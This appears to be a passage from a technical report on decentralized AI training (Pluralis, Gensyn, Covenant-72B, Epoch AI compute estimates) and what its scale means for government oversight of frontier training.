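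The idea comes from academic research. In 2020, Ryabinin and Gusev proposed Learning@home, which divides a model into many small "experts" on volunteers' computers. In *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues put several machines at each stage of the training pipeline and let data take any route through them, so that one failure doesn't break it. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters, or about 13 billion counting each reuse across layers, on cheap interruptible GPUs with network links below 200 megabits per second. Snewin credits both SWARM and Hivemind, the library behind OpenDiLoCo, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*.

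Pipelines become easier to run over slow links as models get wider. The width $d$ is the number of values that represent each token between layers. A stage sends $d$ values per token to the next stage, but each of its layers multiplies them by matrices with about $12d^2$ entries. Doubling the width doubles the traffic and quadruples the computation, so a node needs only half as much bandwidth for the same computing speed. Deepening the model by adding stages works less well because the data makes more trips over the network.

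At current model sizes, the traffic is still far too heavy. A 4,096-token sequence in a model with a width of 5,120 produces 671 megabits of data at every boundary between stages, which takes more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second link. Ordinary compression works badly because the errors accumulate from layer to layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) presents a design that changes the model instead, which Pluralis also calls Protocol Models.

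Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. Ramasinghe and colleagues force all these outputs into the same small subspace, with $k$ dimensions instead of $d$. The total then lies in that subspace too, apart from the starting values for each token and its position. Most of those starting values are fixed, and every node has a copy. If $X$ is the running total, $E$ the fixed starting values and $U$ a shared matrix whose columns span the subspace, the sender transmits

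$$C = (X - E)\,U$$

and the receiver recovers $X = C\,U^{\top} + E$ exactly. Gradients get the same treatment on the way back. In Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter run, $k$ was about 51, which cut traffic 100-fold.

Ramasinghe and colleagues use "lossless" to describe the transmission. The model itself is more constrained, because its layers can write only to a small subspace. The researchers report that this barely affects training, and that an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model split across four regions learned as well as one trained over data-center links.

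Pluralis then opened its runs to the public. The first, Node0, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36 billion tokens in a little over three weeks in 2025. Snewin counts 303 active participants and more than 1,700 GPUs. Many participants had connections slower than 100 megabits per second. Averaging between machines at the same stage often failed, and some machines averaged with only a tenth of their peers. The loss still tracked that of a centralized baseline.

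*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger run, Pluralis-8B, which processed 500 billion tokens in 40 days in May and June 2026 with 330 contributor nodes taking part. A contributor needed only one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a 200-megabit connection. Machines at the same stage took their own training steps, as in DiLoCo, but averaged just 5% of their weights every 20 steps, in the background, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps.

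The system handled 669 arrivals and 607 departures well. It processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a standard H100 cluster. Bandwidth above the minimum made no difference, but nodes with slow response times did less work. Because every stage has to keep pace with the others, Pluralis limited the run to 60 contributors at a time and turned many people away.

The final loss was 2.41. A centralized run did slightly better over the 27,000 of 60,000 steps it covered. Both runs used the same subspace restriction and partial averaging, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little damage, but not how much those changes to the method raised the loss. Pluralis had also scheduled the learning rate to fall over 154,900 steps, enough for about 1.3 trillion tokens, but stopped the run 39% of the way through.

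Pluralis-8B also relied heavily on Pluralis's own machines. They ran the first and last stages, which had 30% of the computing power, and Pluralis kept four more machines in each of the five middle stages. If those were of the same type, Pluralis supplied more than half of the total computing power.

### Can a model exist without anyone holding all of it?

Pluralis wants contributors to own models collectively and earn money from their use. If any participant could copy the finished model, users would have no reason to pay the network. Splitting the model into stages is not enough to prevent this, because someone could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected them all.

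Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose to make pieces from different times incompatible. Suppose one stage ends with a weight matrix $V$ and the next begins with $W$. The network regularly picks a random invertible matrix $T$ and replaces $V$ with $VT$ and $W$ with $T^{-1}W$. Since

$$(VT)(T^{-1}W) = VW,$$

the model behaves as before. But an old copy of $V$ no longer fits a new copy of $W$, and the nodes delete $T$ after using it.

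Long and colleagues tested this on existing models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. Perplexity moved by less than 0.01 after 10,000 such changes. An attacker who combined mismatched pieces and repaired the result by further training needed at least 60% of the tokens required to train from scratch. The protection assumes that each attacker controls only a small share of the machines and cannot choose its stage.

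The plan has not yet worked in a real run. Pluralis had machines in every stage of Pluralis-8B and saved checkpoints of each stage to its own cloud storage, so it could have assembled the model at any time, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. Outsiders could not have collected all the stages by rejoining, but only because Pluralis kept the first and last for itself. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", though they aim for a version without central control.

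Unlike Prime Intellect, Pluralis has continued to pool machines. Its *What is Agora?* lists a September 2026 systems test that trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62 billion tokens, with machines passing data directly to one another. Pluralis has also tried INTELLECT-2's division of labor. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes 14 Macs in four countries generating answers while one data-center GPU trained the model. The model's success rate on biomedical questions rose from 29% to 63%.

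### Gensyn: checking work before paying for it

Gensyn's *GPT@home* argues that volunteers alone will never supply enough computing power. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, reached 2.4 exaFLOPS (2.4 billion billion operations per second) on two million devices during the COVID-19 pandemic. The cluster that trained GPT-4 had a peak of 6.3 exaFLOPS, and newer clusters are far larger. Gensyn's solution is a network that pays people for their machines' work. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) makes a similar argument for Pluralis, citing bitcoin mining, which drew an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022.

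Mining is easier to check than training, though. Anyone can verify a miner's answer almost instantly, while the obvious way to verify a training step is to repeat it. Someone paid by the step could save money by returning made-up results that look plausible.

Gensyn's proposed solution, *Verde* (2025), adapts a technique called refereed delegation, which works roughly as follows:

1. At least two workers do the same training job separately, recording short fingerprints of their progress.
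2. If their final results match, the client accepts them.
3. If not, a referee compares the fingerprints to find the first training step where the workers disagree.
4. Within that step, the referee finds the first operation for which they had the same inputs but got different outputs.
5. The referee repeats that one operation and rejects the worker who got it wrong.

The referee does very little work because it can find the disputed step among 10,000 in 14 comparisons, halving the range each time. The client gets the right result as long as at least one worker is honest.

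This works only if honest workers' results match bit for bit, which Nous found difficult to achieve. Gensyn's RepOps library makes it possible by fixing the order of arithmetic operations, so that different GPUs round the same way. Prime Intellect's TOPLOC doesn't need exact matches because it tolerates small differences, but it checks generated text, not training.

Verde's main drawback is that at least two workers have to do every job. This doubling of computation is a greater loss of efficiency than Pluralis-8B suffered from its scattered machines. *Verde* also lists problems to solve before practical use. Workers might collude, or suffer the same fault because they rent from the same data center. They need to be paid for taking part in disputes as well as for training. A referee running on a blockchain such as Ethereum would also have to work without built-in support for the kind of arithmetic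 that training uses.

RL Swarm, which Gensyn released in 2025, puts much less demand on the network. Each participant trains a separate small model by reinforcement learning and shares answers so the models can learn from one another, whereas in INTELLECT-2 everyone's answers went toward training one model. Adding participants to RL Swarm only increases the number of small models, so RL Swarm doesn't show that Gensyn's network could train a large one.

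## Covenant-72B and the distance to the frontier

Like Gensyn, Covenant AI pays strangers for their computing power, but it has also completed a large run. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. The run was permissionless, meaning anyone with the right hardware could join without the organizer's approval. An average of 16.9 nodes contributed to each of the 6,190 updates, which were about 21 minutes apart, so training took roughly three months.

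The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for work on AI. Bittensor consists of many "subnets", each with its own task, and Covenant AI's training project, Templar, ran on Subnet 3.

### SparseLoCo: rare exchanges of small updates

Covenant AI developed its training method, SparseLoCo, with researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. It combines DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges with DeMo's habit of sending only the largest numbers and keeping the rest for later. One round works like this:

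1. Each node trains alone for 30 inner steps and computes its pseudo-gradient.
2. It adds whatever it left unsent in earlier rounds, reduced by 5%.
3. It cuts the result into blocks of 4,096 numbers, picks the 64 largest in each block and rounds them to 2 bits.
4. It keeps everything it did not send, including the rounding errors, for the next round.
5. It downloads the other nodes' compressed updates, averages them all and subtracts the average from the shared weights.

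For node $r$ with pseudo-gradient $\Delta_r$ and unsent remainder $e_r$, this is

$$\widehat{\Delta}_r = Q\big(\text{Top-}k(\beta e_r + \Delta_r)\big), \qquad e_r \leftarrow \beta e_r + \Delta_r - \widehat{\Delta}_r, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \widehat{\Delta}_r$$

where $Q$ is the rounding, $\beta$ is 0.95, $R$ is the number of nodes and $\theta$ the shared weights. The outer learning rate $\alpha$ was 1 until late in the run, when progress stalled and the team lowered it to 0.65. Unlike DiLoCo, SparseLoCo uses no momentum in the outer step.

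Each number sent takes 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position in the block. A block therefore shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. A more compact code could have stored the positions in about 7.4 bits each, but encoding them this way took too long to be worthwhile.

Lidin and colleagues report that the nodes spent 70 seconds communicating after every 20 minutes of computing, on connections limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These figures don't fit together. A compressed update to 72.7 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes, so uploading it takes

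$$\frac{2.0\ \text{GB} \times 8\ \text{bits per byte}}{0.11\ \text{Gb/s}} \approx 145\ \text{seconds},$$

and downloading the updates of 19 other nodes takes another ten minutes. The nodes would then have computed for about 62% of the time, not the 94.5% in the paper. The sum comes out roughly right if the limits applied to each of a node's eight GPUs separately, but the paper gives them per node. The real connections were probably several times faster than stated.

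### Gauntlet: paying for updates that help

A system called Gauntlet selects which nodes' updates are used. Its validator first runs quick checks on every submission, such as whether the node is in sync with the shared model. For a sample of nodes, it then applies each update to the model and measures how much the error falls on a small batch of text.

The validator measures how much each node's update helps the model on text assigned to that node and on other text. If the node trained on its assigned text, the update should help most with that text. If it helps more with other text, the node gets a negative score, because it may have copied another node's work. The validator keeps a running ranking, so one unlucky batch has little effect on a node's position, and selects up to 20 nodes per round. It also rescales the updates so that no node can dominate the average by sending huge numbers.

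Gauntlet needs much less computation than the duplicate training in Gensyn's Verde, but it gives a weaker guarantee because it measures whether an update is useful, not whether the node computed it correctly. An update that improved the model while planting a hidden flaw would presumably pass. An average of 24.4 nodes submitted updates each round, and nearly a third of the submissions went unused.

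Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join without permission. Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos has a competing system on Bittensor, estimates in *Orion-100B* that such a node rents for about $50 an hour and complains that "almost no one can join". The nodes relied on Cloudflare's commercial storage service to exchange updates, and merged only the updates the validator selected. Lidin and colleagues count at least 70 participants, but these are blockchain identities, and one owner could hold several.

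### How good is the model?

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on their own model, two earlier decentralized ones and three trained in ordinary data centers. The compute column is an estimate. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 to process the text and 4 to work out the gradients.

| Model | Trained over | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
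| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data center | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8 × 10²² | 41.7 | 76.2 |
| LLM360 K2 | Data center | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 |
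| LLaMA-2-70B | Data center | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B is clearly the best of the three decentralized models. It also beats LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, on MMLU with a little over half the compute. But this comparison is weak evidence about SparseLoCo, because the models had different training data. Just before the end of the run, Covenant-72B scored 62.5 on MMLU, below both large data-center models. A final phase on 14 billion tokens of better data, more than a quarter of it instruction data, raised the score to 67.1 but didn't help on HellaSwag, where Covenant-72B stayed behind. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same data in one data center, which nobody has done at this size.

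Consilience is a weak model to compare with Covenant-72B. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so its score of 24.2 is about what guessing would give. The tested version comes from the first part of Nous's unfinished training run, and its training data included a lot of code and non-English text, which these tests don't measure.

The gap to current models is far wider. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) thought people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but found it "a bit old fashioned" for 2026.

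### Who has the largest run?

Nous claimed the largest distributed pre-training run with Consilience in 2025. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues claimed that Covenant-72B was the largest in both model size and compute. Macrocosmos followed with Orion-100B, which has 100 billion parameters. Macrocosmos, like Pluralis, splits the model across participants, so each needs only one GPU. The run used 48 rented A100 GPUs in five US data centers and reached about 65% of the speed of machines in one place.

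But Cruz stopped the Orion-100B run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The run used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 700 times less than Covenant-72B. At Orion's speed, matching Covenant's 1.1 trillion tokens would take almost four years. Orion-100B shows that a very large model can be split over the internet, but it isn't a trained model. 0G, a blockchain company, similarly says that DiLoCoX works at 107 billion parameters, but presents it as a training framework, not a finished model.

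Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest training run, by compute, that many parties have carried out together over the internet. Pluralis-8B, the main run of this kind since then, used about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, a twentieth as much.

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's cofounder Jacob Steeves of secretly controlling the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare alleged that Steeves had cut off token payments to Covenant's subnets and sold tokens to put pressure on the company. Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. TAO lost 15% of its value within two hours. Dare and Steeves had previously coauthored the paper that introduced Gauntlet.

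Dare promised new projects elsewhere, but Covenant AI doesn't seem to have released a larger model since. OpenAgents' *OAPN #3* reports that some people connected to Templar have moved toward OpenAgents' network.

Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3 as a competition called Teutonic. According to TAO Daily, a site that favors Bittensor, he wrote, "We are going to train 1 Trillion," meaning parameters. By August 2026, the competition had produced a much smaller model. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that it has 8.6 billion parameters and scores 75.3 on MMLU, higher than Covenant-72B.

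Teutonic's competitors train separately instead of pooling computing power as Covenant's run did. Each takes the current best model, trains it on whatever data they like and submits the result, which replaces the old model if it predicts text measurably better. Only 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded, and the work behind the others was lost. Dendrite Holdings also doesn't say how many tokens went into the model or whether anyone checked the training data for test questions, so the high score is hard to interpret.

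### Epoch AI's estimate

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest conventional ones, such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

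Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to prevent this. In its example, sending 4 bits per number instead of 8, and only a quarter of the numbers, would allow a model eight times as large as INTELLECT-1. Because a larger model also needs more data, training it would take 64 times the compute. Sending updates while training continues could double the model's size again and quadruple the compute. The resulting run would use about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a thirtieth of Grok 4's training compute.

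SparseLoCo compresses updates much more than this example assumes, which supports Epoch AI's view. However, each SparseLoCo node downloads every other node's update. In a 1,000-node network training a model of Covenant's size, each node would download 2 terabytes per round, so a much larger network would need a different way to merge updates. Adding nodes may also make training less efficient. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute for the same result.

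Epoch AI is more pessimistic about gathering enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train GPT-4 but not a current frontier model. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data center, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but concludes that they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

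Epoch AI's analysis seems to overstate the speed of Covenant's network, which it gives as 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 300 times slower than a frontier data center. At that speed, Covenant-72B would have taken six days to train. The batch sizes and times that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second with all 20 nodes, nearly 4,000 times slower than a frontier data center. This lower speed also fits Epoch AI's own range, since Folding@home's peak was 30 times higher.

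### The gap in late 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1,000 times Covenant-72B's total, so the gap based on published figures hasn't changed. The actual gap has probably widened, because Grok 4 dates from July 2025 and leading companies rarely publish these figures. If the largest runs kept growing 5-fold a year, they would now be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10,000 times Covenant-72B's total.

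Decentralized runs have also not kept up their 20-fold growth. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which finished 16 months before the Covenant paper came out. That is growth of about 5-fold a year, no faster than at the frontier, and no larger decentralized run seems to have followed.

On the other hand, a good model may not need the largest run. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. A reply points out that "mostly" means the largest models could have used more. Compared with a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP, Covenant-72B is only about 200-fold behind in compute.

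### The case for optimism

AI hardware costs far more per watt than bitcoin mining hardware, which makes the comparison that Alexander Long of Pluralis draws between decentralized training and bitcoin mining less encouraging. Bitcoin mining uses 17 gigawatts, much more than any AI data center, but has attracted only $30 billion of equipment. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that ten gigawatts of AI capacity would cost about $240 billion in buildings and servers. At that rate, 17 gigawatts would cost around $400 billion.

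Enough chips exist outside the five companies that own the most for a decentralized network to match the largest known data center, which has the equivalent of about 700,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide in December 2025, and those five companies held 71% of them, leaving about 4.6 million for everyone else. A network would have to attract roughly 15% of that remainder, and most of the owners presumably have other uses for their chips.

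The main advantage of splitting the model is that someone can join for $1.25 an hour. Cruz argues that it also makes decentralized training cheaper, but the cost of a given amount of training is about the same. A full copy of Orion-100B, on 16 GPUs, costs $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant node, and by the two groups' own figures it does little more than a third as much computing.

### One company, many sites

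The outlook is very different for a company that links its own data centers. Epoch AI worked out how to spread a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 100 times as much as Grok 4's training.

The sites would exchange full gradients after every step, with no need for DiLoCo or compression, over 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber carrying 6 million gigabits per second. Each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, compared with nearly five seconds of computing, so training would last at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centers would cost. Nvidia has already tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

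Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power, because linking several sites requires more permits and adds more things that can fail. A company that does spread training across sites can buy the bandwidth that Covenant and Pluralis lack.

### What the gap means for regulation

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that governments can find whoever is training a frontier model, because training one takes enormous data centers. Spreading a training run over several sites doesn't weaken that assumption much. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier run, however they distribute it. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases, cloud providers know who rents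 large amounts of compute, and long fiber links require visible construction.

Training over the internet would be harder to monitor, but for now it is too small to matter much. Covenant's network would need almost 40 years to do 10²⁶ FLOP. It also had obvious points where a government could have intervened, including Cloudflare, the validator's operator and the owners of the B200s. A network designed to avoid regulators could replace Cloudflare's storage service fairly easily, but it would still need the chips.

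Transformer identifies reinforcement learning as the main exception, because it needs less communication between chips. As this stage takes up more of the total compute, a developer could generate answers outside large data centers, as INTELLECT-2 did.

A more immediate problem for such rules may be how little compute a strong model needs. backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large clusters will fail if 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train one. By Epoch AI's figures, a site with about 4% of a frontier data center's computing power could do that much in 100 days. It would need no special training method, and inspectors who watched only the largest sites would miss it.
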